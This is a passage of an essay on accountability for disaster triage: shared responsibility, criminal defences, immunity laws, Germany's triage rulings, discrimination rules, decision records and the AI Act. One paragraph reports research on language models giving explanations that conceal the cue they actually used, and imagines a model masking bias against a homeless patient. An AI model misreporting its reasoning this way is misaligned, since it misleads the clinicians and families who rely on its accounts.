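The shortage caused five deaths, because no choice the officer could reasonably have made would have saved those people. The officer's choice caused two more. The officer, the hospital and whoever wrote the rule should explain those two deaths. The government should explain the other five, if it could reasonably have provided more ventilators and staff. No real review could find such exact figures, since nobody can see how refused patients would have fared, but asking about the shortage and the choice separately keeps reviewers from treating an explanation of one as an explanation of both.

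A triage officer who makes a careless choice is not excused by the shortage, however shameful it is, because the officer can still give the last ventilator to the wrong patient. A sound decision also does not justify the shortage.

Not every shortage is somebody's fault. In December 2020 the Covid vaccine had only just become available, and no government could have had enough for everyone on the first day. Leonard expected Stanford to receive nearly 25,000 doses by the end of the month, so most of its residents faced a delay of days or weeks, which was still dangerous for people treating Covid patients. Ventilators and trained staff are different because governments can pay for them years ahead, but keeping enough for the worst imaginable pandemic would take money from patients who need care now. Officials should therefore have to show that they considered the risk and had good reasons for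 the capacity they chose, but they should not be blamed just for failing to foresee the exact size of the emergency.

It is harder to hold officials to account for decisions made long ago. The officer's choice is tied to a date and a named patient, but the decision to buy fewer ventilators may be a line in a budget from ten years earlier, signed by a minister who has since left office. Her successor can explain the records and repair the stockpile, but should not take personal blame for someone else's decision.

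### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

Dividing responsibility among six parties could make matters worse for a grieving family. The hospital can refer them to the developer, the developer can refer them to the people who wrote the rule, and those people can say that local staff were free to depart from it. Even if each answer is true, the family may never learn why the patient did not get a ventilator. People who object to shared responsibility are right that this happens, and the simplest remedy is to make one person answer for everything.

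One person cannot truthfully explain decisions that she did not make or understand. If the triage officer has to answer for the training data, she takes the blame for something she did not control. If the hospital's chief executive answers for everything, the patient's family can at least hold someone with power responsible, but the developer and the government may have less reason to correct their own mistakes.

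A better solution is to assign the roles before the emergency. The hospital can name the person who approves the tool, the person who tests it on local records, and the person who may suspend it. Its contract can require the developer to explain faults. The hospital can also name one senior clinician who must give families a full account and get any missing information from everyone else. That clinician need not take the blame for what she reports. Sharing this kind of responsibility does not make anyone less answerable for their own part, so the tester can be fully answerable for the test and the officer for her override.

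Assigning roles works only if it changes what people can do. Longo warns that logs, reviews and formal authorisations may show control on paper without helping anyone to exercise judgment. A tester who gets the formula an hour before release is little use, and so is a safety officer who would have to defy the chief executive to stop it. People can also each do their own job properly and still miss a fault in how their work fits together. At Stanford, one person might have known that residents had no fixed location while another assumed that every employee had one. To catch such a fault, someone has to run the finished rule on the real list of people, count who falls on each side of the cutoff, and have the authority to delay the release if the result makes no sense.

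## What does the law excuse in an emergency, and what does it still require?

A clinician who gives a family a full account of a triage decision may worry that a prosecutor or the family's lawyer will use that account against her. Courts can protect her by treating the decision as right, or by excusing her even if it was wrong. Legislatures can bar most claims over the decision. Each protection affects the family differently, and some leave the hospital or the software developer exposed to liability.

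### Necessity and duress

Criminal lawyers distinguish justifications from excuses. A justification means the act was right, or at least permissible, while an excuse means the act was wrong but the circumstances would make it unfair to punish the person.

Necessity is usually a justification. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, people may break a law if they believe they must do so to avoid a greater harm. For example, a driver may swerve across a private garden to avoid hitting a child. Duress is an excuse for people who commit a crime because someone threatens violence that a person of reasonable firmness could not resist, as when a clerk opens a safe at gunpoint.

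Necessity fits triage much better than duress does. Nobody is threatening the triage officer, and she claims that she chose correctly, not that she gave in. A hospital that pleaded duress would be admitting that its protocol was wrong. English courts also accept duress of circumstances, where the pressure comes from a danger instead of a person, but they do not allow duress as a defence to murder.

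Courts have also been reluctant to accept necessity as a defence to killing. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked English sailors had killed and eaten a dying cabin boy to stay alive. The judges convicted them of murder, partly because they saw no acceptable way to measure one life against another. The Crown then reduced the death sentences to six months in prison, which came close to excusing the men without justifying what they had done.

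Refusing someone a ventilator is different, because a doctor with one ventilator cannot treat two patients. German lawyers call this a collision of duties. If the two duties to treat are equal, the doctor acts lawfully whichever patient she chooses. Many of these lawyers think the rule does not cover withdrawal triage, because the duty not to kill the patient already on the ventilator outweighs the duty to rescue someone else. The German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, took a similar view in March 2020. It thought withdrawal from a patient who still needed treatment could not be lawful, but that a doctor who did it conscientiously, under transparent criteria, could expect leniency. A hospital cannot build a protocol on that advice, because it would be telling staff to act unlawfully and hoping that a court would be lenient.

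A machine's recommendation does not make an act necessary. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who carelessly judges an act necessary can still be guilty of a crime that requires only negligence. An officer who relied on a ranking would therefore have to show that her reliance was reasonable, which would be difficult if she had noticed that the software was using another patient's blood tests.

### Memorial Medical Center

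The best-known criminal investigation of disaster triage in the United States concerned Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, where no machine assisted with triage. Hurricane Katrina struck the city on 29 August 2005, and floodwater cut off the hospital. The backup generators failed two days later, leaving staff to care for patients in extreme heat without lifts or working ventilators.

Sheri Fink's *The Deadly Choices at Memorial* (2009), written for ProPublica and The New York Times Magazine, reconstructs the events. Early on, doctors agreed that babies, pregnant women and critically ill adults should leave first. One senior doctor proposed that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders should go last, because he thought they had the least to lose. Staff later sorted patients into three groups. Those who could sit up or walk went first, and the sickest patients and those with do-not-resuscitate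 orders went last. New York's ventilator protocol, by contrast, does not exclude patients because of such orders.

Searchers found 45 bodies at the hospital. Fink concluded that staff had injected at least 17 patients with morphine, the sedative midazolam, or both, after rescuers had finally begun evacuating the building. In July 2006 Louisiana's attorney general, Charles Foti, had the surgeon Anna Pou and two nurses, Cheri Landry and Lori Budo, arrested on accusations of second-degree murder in four of the deaths. Pou denied murder and said she had been trying to relieve suffering. Prosecutors dropped the case against the nurses, who testified before a grand jury. In July 2007 the grand jury declined to indict Pou.

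A grand jury gives no reasons, so its refusal to indict Pou did not establish that the disaster justified the injections. The jurors may have doubted that the drugs caused the deaths or that Pou intended to kill anyone. They may also have thought it wrong to prosecute someone who had stayed to help. Foti complained that the jurors had not heard from the forensic experts his office had hired.

A necessity defence would not have fitted the injections well either. Deciding the order of evacuation was triage, because giving one patient a helicopter seat meant another could not have it. Injecting morphine does not allocate a scarce resource, and whether it is lawful depends on the dose, the patient's condition and the doctor's purpose. Calling every act in a disaster "triage" would extend the defence to acts that do not involve rationing.

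Patients and families brought a civil suit against Tenet Healthcare, the company that had owned the hospital, over its emergency power and evacuation plans. In 2011 Tenet agreed to pay $25 million without admitting fault. The suit dealt with decisions made long before the storm, which the criminal case against three staff members could not have done.

According to Fink, Pou then helped to write and pass three Louisiana laws that protect health professionals from most civil suits over their work in disasters, except in cases of wilful misconduct. The laws also encourage prosecutors to wait for a medical panel's findings before deciding whether to bring charges.

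### Immunity during the pandemic

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act) is a broad US federal immunity law. It lets the health secretary declare certain drugs, vaccines and devices countermeasures to a public health threat. People and organisations that make, distribute or use them are then immune from claims for losses connected with that use. The main exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a claimant must prove to an unusually high standard in one federal court. Some injured patients can apply to a federal compensation fund instead.

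The Covid-19 declaration covered devices as well as vaccines, and in December 2020 the health department amended it to deal with scarcity. Withholding a countermeasure from one person to give it to another could now count as part of its use. The department gave the example of a single vaccine dose that goes to the more vulnerable of two people. The same reasoning seems to cover a ventilator, but it would be harder to apply to a hospital that left ventilators in a storeroom, where they benefited nobody. The department later extended the declaration to the end of 2029. The act bars only claims for losses, so it does not prevent a criminal prosecution.

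In April 2020, New York's legislature passed the Emergency or Disaster Treatment Protection Act, which gave hospitals, nursing homes and health workers civil and criminal immunity for care provided in good faith and affected by the pandemic. The immunity did not cover gross negligence or recklessness, but under the Act, decisions resulting from a shortage of resources or staff counted as neither. A nursing home that had employed too few people could therefore cite its own shortage as a defence.

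Lawmakers narrowed the act in August 2020, after thousands of deaths in nursing homes. In January 2021 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, recommended ending the immunity and warned that it could protect decisions made for financial reasons. The legislature repealed the act that April. A state appeals court ruled in 2022 that the repeal did not apply to earlier events, so some families whose relatives died in 2020 still could not sue.

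### For and against immunity

Supporters of immunity argue that a doctor should not have to choose between following a rationing protocol and protecting herself. If she fears being sued by the patient she refuses, she may give the ventilator to whoever has the most assertive family, or keep it on a patient who can no longer benefit. The same fear may keep some staff from volunteering. A jury hearing the case years later may also struggle to imagine the shortage.

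But ordinary negligence law already allows for some of this, because the usual test is what a reasonable doctor would have done in the same circumstances. Immunity adds protection mainly for people who failed that test or would have needed a trial to show they passed it. It also removes the family's usual means of obtaining documents and questioning witnesses. A lawsuit may be their only way to find out why a relative did not get a ventilator, so ending liability can weaken answerability too.

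The two groups that benefit also differ in how much control they have over the shortage. An officer who chooses among patients has little, whereas a company that owns a nursing home decides how many people to employ. Lawmakers could protect the officer without protecting the company, and could make immunity conditional on following a published protocol, recording the decision and explaining it to the family. Britain instead used indemnity. The Coronavirus Act 2020 allowed the government to pay negligence damages on behalf of health workers who had no other cover, so the patient could still claim and the worker did not have to pay.

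### Does immunity cover reliance on a tool?

Neither law was written with triage software in mind. Under New York's act, a doctor who followed a score in good faith would probably have been immune, because the act covered her decision however she reached it. The company that sold the software would have had a weaker claim to protection, because it was neither a hospital nor a health worker.

Under the PREP Act, a doctor who used a ranking to allocate a ventilator could argue that any claim was about the use of the ventilator, which is a countermeasure. Software might itself count as a countermeasure if regulators had authorised it as a device for the emergency, but a spreadsheet or printed chart almost certainly would not. The act also protects "program planners", including people who set policy or give technical advice on distributing a countermeasure. This could cover the officials who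 wrote a protocol and perhaps the developer who advised them. If courts accepted all these arguments, everyone involved might be immune from a family's claim, including people who had months to test the tool.

### Germany's duty to protect disabled patients

Immunity limits a doctor's liability after a triage decision. Germany tried to regulate the decision itself, after people with severe disabilities complained that doctors would put them last in a shortage. No hospital had refused them treatment, but they argued that parliament had violated the constitution by leaving triage to medical associations.

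Germany's Federal Constitutional Court agreed with eight of the nine complainants in its order of 16 December 2021, *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations*. The constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and the court held that the state must also protect disabled people from such treatment by others. Lawmakers normally have wide discretion over how to do this, but the court found that they had a specific duty to act on triage because lives were at stake and the people at risk could not protect themselves.

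The court's press release, *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021), explains why the guidelines of the German intensive-care association, DIVI, were not enough. They ruled out ranking patients by disability, but they were not binding. They also counted other serious illnesses and frailty against a patient, and experts had told the court that doctors often misjudge disabled people's lives. A doctor could therefore follow the guidelines in good faith and still treat a disability as a sign of poor prospects. The court accepted survival as a criterion only if it meant surviving the present illness.

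The court left the rules to Parliament, which could set criteria, require several people to take part in each decision, require proper documentation, or improve training. Parliament's measures had to avoid overburdening hospitals so much that more patients died, and they had to leave final responsibility for medical judgements with the attending doctors.

### Section 5c

Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. It applied only when an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage, so it would not have covered a train crash. *Germany*, a 2025 legal note by the Library of Congress, summarises the rules:

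- Doctors could allocate treatment only according to a patient's current, short-term probability of survival, and could not consider disability, age or frailty.
- Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.
- Doctors could not carry out withdrawal triage, which German lawyers call ex-post triage.
- Further rules dealt with documentation, supervision and notification.

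The survival criterion would have ruled out the Pittsburgh-type score, which adds points for illnesses that shorten life in the long term. A scoring tool also could not have added points for age, as Hermsen and colleagues did, although age improved their predictions of who would leave hospital alive. To reduce the risk of discrimination, lawmakers thus accepted that doctors might predict survival less accurately. A trained model could undermine that choice without using age directly, if it inferred age from kidney function or prescriptions.

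A machine could not have replaced either doctor, but it could have made their two examinations less independent. If both doctors saw the same ranking before they examined the patients, they might agree only because they had both followed it.

The ban on withdrawal limited who could benefit from the other triage rules. Suppose all 30 beds in a unit are full and a woman with a good chance of survival arrives. Under section 5c, she has to wait until a patient recovers, dies or stops benefiting from treatment. The survival criterion affects who gets the free bed only if others are waiting too. A January 2024 post on Verfassungsblog, a German legal blog, argued that the ban made the other rules practically irrelevant. This seems slightly overstated, because beds become free during a surge, but in a full hospital the order of arrival would have mattered a great deal.

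### The order that voided it

Fourteen specialists in emergency and intensive care challenged section 5c with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. They claimed it violated their freedom of conscience and freedom to practise their profession.

The court rejected the first claim because the doctors had described their work without identifying specific treatment decisions. It accepted the second in its order of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November. Doctors' professional freedom includes choosing suitable treatment, and only a law that met every constitutional requirement could restrict it. Section 5c did not meet them all because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The constitution lets the parliament legislate to fight infectious disease, but the court thought section 5c dealt with a pandemic's consequences. Powers that the constitution does not assign to the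 federation belong to the 16 states. Two of the eight judges dissented.

The court declared the whole section void (notice in the federal law gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). According to the Library of Congress note, the section is now treated as if it had never been in force.

The court did not rule on the substance of the ban on withdrawal or any other rule in section 5c. A state could therefore pass the same ban again, and a court would have to consider it afresh. The order also does not make withdrawal triage lawful, because the general law of homicide still applies. A doctor who withdrew a ventilator from a patient who still needed it would face the same dispute about the collision of duties as in 2020.

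The law firm Heuking, in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), advises that doctors' legal risk has fallen, probably only temporarily, because nobody can accuse them of breaching section 5c. But they must still meet professional standards, and choosing the patient with the best short-term chance of survival will not necessarily protect them. They also can no longer cite section 5c in their own defence, so the advice may be too optimistic for a doctor who would have followed the section anyway.

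Many doctors welcomed the order. An editorial in the Hessisches Ärzteblatt, *Besser spät als nie* (2025), argued that no statute could regulate triage, because each decision needs medical and ethical judgement about an individual. That is a good objection to a law that ranks patients. It is weaker against a law that forbids certain reasons, because doctors can still assess a patient's lungs when they are barred from counting his wheelchair against him.

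### What the states have done since

The 2021 duty to protect disabled people still stands, but it is less clear who has to fulfil it. A November 2025 post on Verfassungsblog complained that the court had found "the legislature" in breach of its duty, then told the same parliament four years later that it was not the legislature responsible. Two days after the court published its order, the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules at once, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025).

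Progress has been slow. In December 2025 Berlin's government answered *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, a written question from Catrin Wahlen, a Green member of the city's parliament. The government accepted that the states now had the power to legislate and said it wanted the same rules in all 16, but gave no timetable.

In its April 2026 *Positionspapier*, the German Disability Council (Deutscher Behindertenrat) proposes keeping the ban on withdrawal and allowing triage only after a formal finding that the health system has collapsed. Hospitals would appoint trained representatives to speak for disabled patients, and staff would record the facts and assumptions behind each decision. The council would also forbid doctors to compare the odds of patients who all have a real prospect of surviving. New York's protocol has a similar ban within each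 colour, but combines it with a lottery. The council does not explain how doctors should choose between these patients without comparing their odds.

In June 2026, Germany's state health ministers agreed, with no votes against, that the country needs a statute to protect disabled people and give doctors legal certainty. The court had told lawmakers to act "as soon as possible" more than four years earlier. The ministers' resolution, in the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), commissions a legal opinion on whether the states can pass the rules themselves or need a federal law. The opinion is also meant to propose wording for the statute.

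### Discrimination complaints in the United States

American disability groups also acted before any hospital had openly rationed ventilators. From March 2020 they filed complaints with the civil rights office of the federal health department. The law already prohibited disability discrimination by hospitals that receive federal money, and the office made clear that the emergency had not suspended those protections.

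One complaint concerned an older Alabama plan that treated severe intellectual disability as a reason not to ventilate someone. The office announced in April 2020 that the state had removed the plan. In later agreements, Tennessee stopped excluding people for certain disabilities, and Utah stopped considering long-term life expectancy. These agreements show what the office would accept, but no court ruled on whether the original plans were unlawful.

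Some of the agreements also dealt with how staff calculate scores. A woman with cerebral palsy who is fully alert but has never been able to speak gets 1 point for speech on the Glasgow Coma Scale instead of 5, so her total is 11 instead of 15. That adds two points to her SOFA score. If her other organs account for 6 points, she has 8, and she moves from red to yellow under New York's protocol because of a disability that has nothing to do with her present illness. The remedy is to adjust the score for her usual condition. Software can do this only if someone has recorded that condition and the program is designed to use it.

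### A federal rule on decision-support tools

In May 2024 the health department issued a more general rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 92.210 of the regulations forbids hospitals and other covered providers to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability when they use tools that support decisions about patient care. The definition includes tools that are not automated, so the rule covers a SOFA chart on paper as well as a trained model.

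Providers must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use variables that measure these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital that added age to SOFA would have to examine that choice, though the rule does not forbid it as section 5c apparently did. The rule is harder to apply to SOFA alone, which does not include race but uses a creatinine measurement that can overstate the risk for Black patients. The required search for suspect variables might not catch this problem, but the general ban on discrimination could still apply.

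The duties to identify such tools and reduce the risk took effect on 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension to gender identity, but the duties concerning race, age and disability were still in force at the end of that year. The rule applies to the provider using the tool. A developer that receives no federal health funding may have no duty under it, so a hospital has to obtain the information it needs through its contract with the developer.

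### Software as a product

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim against the developer. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive covers software and AI systems, whether they run on a hospital's computer or over the internet. Free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

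A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Breaching mandatory safety rules, including relevant ones in the EU AI Act, can lead to a presumption of defect. Developers may be liable for defects that their updates introduce. A developer can argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence.

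Information by itself is not a product under the directive, so the directive would probably not cover a published triage chart, even if it covered a program that applied the same chart. A hospital that only uses the program is not normally its manufacturer, but could become one by substantially modifying it. Claims against the hospital for choosing the tool badly, or against the officer for following it carelessly, would still depend on national negligence law.

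Causation would be hard to prove in triage. In the earlier example, patients A and B tie under New York's rules if B's missing bilirubin result counts as normal. Suppose the software makes that mistake, B wins the draw, and A dies. Without the defect, A would have had the ventilator, but A's family would still have to show that A would probably have survived on it. The developer could point to other possible causes of A's death, and to the officer who could have telephoned the laboratory.

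## What must be recorded while the emergency is under way?

A court can easily establish that the officer called the laboratory if she noted the call at the time. Otherwise, it has to rely on what she and the ward staff remember, perhaps years later and after everyone has learned that the patient died.

### Why later accounts are weaker

People's memory of what they expected shifts once they know what happened. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The two reported in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) that the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had occurred. An officer who thought a patient had a fair chance may later sincerely recall that she never expected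 him to live, and a colleague may be just as sure that the danger was obvious.

Running the same patient's data through the software again may not reproduce the original output, because the developer may have updated the model since the emergency or the hospital may have changed a setting, such as the level of risk at which a patient becomes urgent. A language model can give two different answers to the same question even on the same day. The hospital therefore has to save the output, along with the version, the settings and any written instructions to the model. It also has to save the inputs, because the patient's chart will include test results that came back later, and a reader could easily assume that the tool had them.

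### A record for patients A and B

In the earlier case, patients A and B tie for the last ventilator under New York's protocol because B's bilirubin result is missing. This invented record of that case shows the minimum that the officer and the software should save between them.

| Item | Reason for recording it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | limits hindsight to what anyone could have known then | request at 02:40, decision at 02:52 |
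| Resources free | shows whether the shortage was real | one ventilator; a porter checked the store at 02:30; two nearby hospitals had none to lend |
| Patients considered | a priority means little without the alternatives | A and B, by code number; no blue or yellow patient was on a ventilator |
| Inputs the tool had | exposes old readings or another patient's results | A: six organ scores, total 6; B: five organ scores, total 7 |
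| Inputs it lacked | shows where the tool filled a gap | B's bilirubin, counted as 0 points |
| Version and output | lets someone test the same tool again | 2015 chart, original SOFA, software 3.2; A red, B red, draw lots |
| Decision | separates the advice from what happened | ventilator to A, without a draw; high-flow oxygen for B |
| Reason for override | shows whether evidence supported the departure | ward nurse reported at 02:48 that B had jaundice; officer estimated 3 points for the liver, so B has 10 and is yellow |
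| Decider | identifies who can explain the decision | Dr Lind, triage officer, on shift since 19:00 |
| What the patient or family heard | shows whether they got the real reason | at 03:10 B's doctor told B's sister that B would have had a ventilator in normal times |

The entry on free resources would have caught the case of the clinician who did not know that new ventilators had reached the hospital. The last entry helps prevent a family from being told that a decision was made on medical grounds when the reason was a shortage.

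The record also protects the officer if her estimate was wrong. If the laboratory's result gives B's liver only 1 point, B's total is 8, which is still yellow. If it gives 0 points, B should have been in the draw, but anyone reading the record can see that she misjudged one organ, on evidence she named, and did not simply prefer A.

Recording missing inputs is especially important when machines gather the data. Longo describes a test in which a drone's heart-rate measurement failed in one third of recordings. A log that kept only the successful readings would make such a system look far more reliable than it was. He also describes an aerial triage system with a separate "violet" category for casualties whom nobody can ethically declare dead from a distance. This is a good model for a record because a black tag would hide the uncertainty about whether the person is dead.

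### What published protocols ask for

Under the São Paulo hospital guide by Satomi and colleagues, which is not a Brazilian national rule, each patient's priority is set by at least two senior managers, such as the heads of intensive care and the emergency department. Staff must write in the patient's medical record how they reached the decision, and must tell the patient or a legal representative what treatment the patient will get. The guide does not list what the entry should contain.

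*Developing a Thai national critical care allocation guideline during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Marshall, Archer and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft guideline under which hospitals would enter every assessment and allocation decision in a central registry. Hospital staff who had no part in the original decision, or outside experts, could then review the entries. Each hospital would use at least two of four measures, including SOFA and a frailty scale, and apply them in the same order to everyone.

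The Thai draft has no cut-off score and ranks patients only against each other, so one patient's chart could not show why someone else went first, though a registry can. Families can request a chart more easily than a registry record, but a chart cannot include other patients' names. A hospital could keep the full comparison in a registry under code numbers and copy the rest of the record into each patient's chart.

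Participants in the Thai consultations also considered and rejected an appeal process. Civil society groups wanted one, while doctors and lawyers worried about the extra pressure on physicians. Participants also feared that appeals would cause delays and favour wealthier families. They decided to rely instead on regular, open conversations between doctors and relatives. The registry covers only assessments and decisions, so it would contain no record of these conversations. Officials put the draft on hold in mid-2020, when Thailand was averaging fewer than three new cases a day.

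Neither document calls for staff to record which resources were free, which data were missing or which version of a tool was used. The omission is understandable because both were written for scores that people add up by hand, but a hospital adopting either one today would need to add these items.

### Seconds and attention

On the worst day of the New York simulation, a triage officer would have had 29 refusals and withdrawals to record. At three minutes each, the records would take 87 minutes. With four minutes per patient, she would have one minute left to think about each. If software filled in everything except her reasons and the conversation with the family, and those took her 30 seconds per record, the total would be under 15 minutes.

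Software can easily record the time, the user's login, the inputs, any missing data, the software version, the output and the option the officer selected. It can record the number of free ventilators only if someone keeps the count up to date. It cannot capture a telephone call to the ward or the officer's reasons. It can record that she opened B's chart, but not whether she read it. A menu of reasons saves time, but tired staff will tend to pick "clinical judgement", which doesn't explain the decision. It would be better for the officer to dictate a sentence, or for a colleague to write while she talks.

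At a crash site, a rescuer who sorts a casualty in under a minute can't fill in ten fields. The tag, with a time and the rescuer's initials, may have to serve as the record. The rescuer can add details at the end of the shift if the addition has its own timestamp and leaves the original entry unchanged. Hospitals need the same rule, and paper forms in case the power fails.

Longo reports that robotics researchers have proposed an "ethical black box", a log that reveals any later tampering. Such a log would also be useful in a hospital, because a family has little reason to trust a file that the hospital could have edited after the patient died.

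### Explanations written by the machine

Many tools attach an explanation to their output. For a points score, that explanation can be filed as the reason for the decision, because the total is the sum of the six organ scores.

An explanation of a trained model's prediction usually estimates how much each input mattered. It comes from the model's calculations but simplifies them. If low blood pressure and a fast heart rate usually occur together, one method may attribute the same prediction mostly to blood pressure and another mostly to heart rate.

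A language model's explanation is weaker evidence still, because the model generates it the same way it generates any other text. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's researchers found a similar problem in 2025 in models that reason step by step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. Both studies tested older models on exam-style questions, so the rates may not carry over to triage with newer models, but a hospital cannot assume that the problem has gone.

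A model might rank a patient lower because a nurse's note mentions that he is homeless, then write an explanation about his pulse and temperature. The hospital should still save the explanation, because it may have influenced the triage officer, but should label it as part of the model's output. To find out whether homelessness affected the ranking, someone has to run the same version of the model several times with and without that detail. This is possible only if the hospital or developer has kept that version and the original note. Longo argues that an explanation is of little use unless someone has the power to check the result and correct it.

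### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that classify emergency calls, those that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and those that triage patients in emergency healthcare. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the act as amended in July 2026. The act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, so a spreadsheet that only adds up SOFA points probably falls outside it. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, including the battlefield tools that DARPA and Dstl have tested.

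High-risk systems must record events automatically. Developers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for a public inquiry, which may start years later. Developers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator in the fifth year might have a description of how the model worked but no record of the output the officer saw.

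For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the act lists what a log must contain, including who verified the result. It has no such list for triage. A triage log could therefore comply without showing how many ventilators were free, why the officer overrode the tool or what the family was told.

Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override it and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The act does not mention time, the resource an officer is most likely to lack in a surge. It requires two people to confirm a biometric match in most cases, but does not require this for a triage ranking.

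Before first use, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, the arrangements for oversight and the way to complain. For a ventilator tool, a hospital would record in this assessment that the score can overstate the risk for Black patients. The July amendments let a hospital refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same material.

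A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, then the authorities. Under Article 73 of the original act, the developer has at most ten days to report a death, although medical devices mostly follow their own reporting rules. The definition of a serious incident covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm. This definition fits triage badly, because a patient may die after a low ranking even if the tool worked as intended. The authorities may miss real faults if hospitals report every such death, but if hospitals report none, a badly chosen cut-off could go unnoticed because the software applied it correctly.

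Hospitals must tell patients that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Article 86 also gives a person seriously harmed by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right belongs to the affected person, and it is uncertain whether a deceased patient's relatives could use it.

### Emergency use and the postponed dates

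Normally, a developer must show that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements before anyone uses it. Under Article 46, a national authority can allow earlier use for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health, while the developer completes that process. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the requirements, so the duties on logs and oversight still apply in an emergency. For medical devices, only the exceptions in device law apply.

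Civil protection authorities may start using a system at once if there is a specific and imminent threat to life, and request authorisation during or after its use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop using the system and immediately discard all its results and outputs. Discarding outputs makes sense for surveillance data, but it could seriously undermine accountability in triage. A family whose relative waited for an ambulance because of an unauthorised ranking would need those outputs. It is unclear whether the rule would extend to copies in medical records. Lawmakers could fix the problem by requiring authorities to seal the outputs instead.

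None of the main duties has started yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the duties for triage systems were due to begin. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves that date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage model that is also a medical device could fall into both categories, and the clause on dates does not specify which date would apply. The delay does not cover the rights to an explanation or the incident reports, but both depend on the high-risk classification, so they probably have little effect before the new dates.

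If a system is already in use when the AI Act's duties begin, they apply only after a significant change to its design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore buy a triage model in 2026 and never come under these duties if nobody redesigned it. In a pandemic this winter, European hospitals would have to keep decision records under medical law or their own rules, not the AI Act.

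### The American approach

In the United States, much depends on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a tool as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on the recommendation itself.

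The FDA explains how it interprets that exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally remains a device, because a clinician may have no time to review the basis for its recommendation. Many triage tools would fall into this category. The revision is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The status of a tool that only ranks patients for a ventilator is less clear, because it recommends an allocation, not a diagnosis or a treatment.

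The guidance is not binding and does not require a hospital to log individual decisions. If the tool counts as a device, other rules require the hospital to report a death to which the tool may have contributed, normally within ten working days. That duty does not apply if the tool is exempt. The exemption depends on whether a clinician could check the recommendation, but a decision record would show whether she actually checked it.

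### Do full records invite lawsuits?

Doctors understandably fear writing "no ventilator because of shortage" in a chart, because it gives the family's lawyer a central fact in the doctor's own words. A form completed at three in the morning will also contain mistakes, and a lawyer can make a wrong time look like dishonesty. Staff who expect this may write with a future court in mind and leave out their doubts, which would make the record less useful to everyone.

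But leaving out the reasons removes only the officer's explanation. The family already knows the patient had no ventilator, and the software log, bed count and staff messages may all survive. Under Germany's Civil Code, if a doctor fails to document an essential medical measure, a court presumes that she did not take it. An officer who telephoned the ward about B's jaundice but made no note could be treated as if she had never called.

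There is some evidence that openness need not increase claims. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no control group, and claims may have been falling across Michigan anyway. It also concerned errors in ordinary care, and a family may react differently to learning that the hospital deliberately chose another patient.

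A full record could hurt a careful officer who made an honest mistake. That worries me more than the risk of exposing a careless officer, which is not a good reason to let her avoid keeping a record. Hospitals can reduce the risk to careful officers by keeping the form short and factual, and by sending opinions about what went wrong to a separate, confidential safety process. US federal law protects some of these confidential reports from use in lawsuits, but not the medical record itself. The hospital's lawyers should approve the form before an emergency so that staff don't have to decide during it how much is safe to write.

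## How should the decisions be reviewed afterwards?

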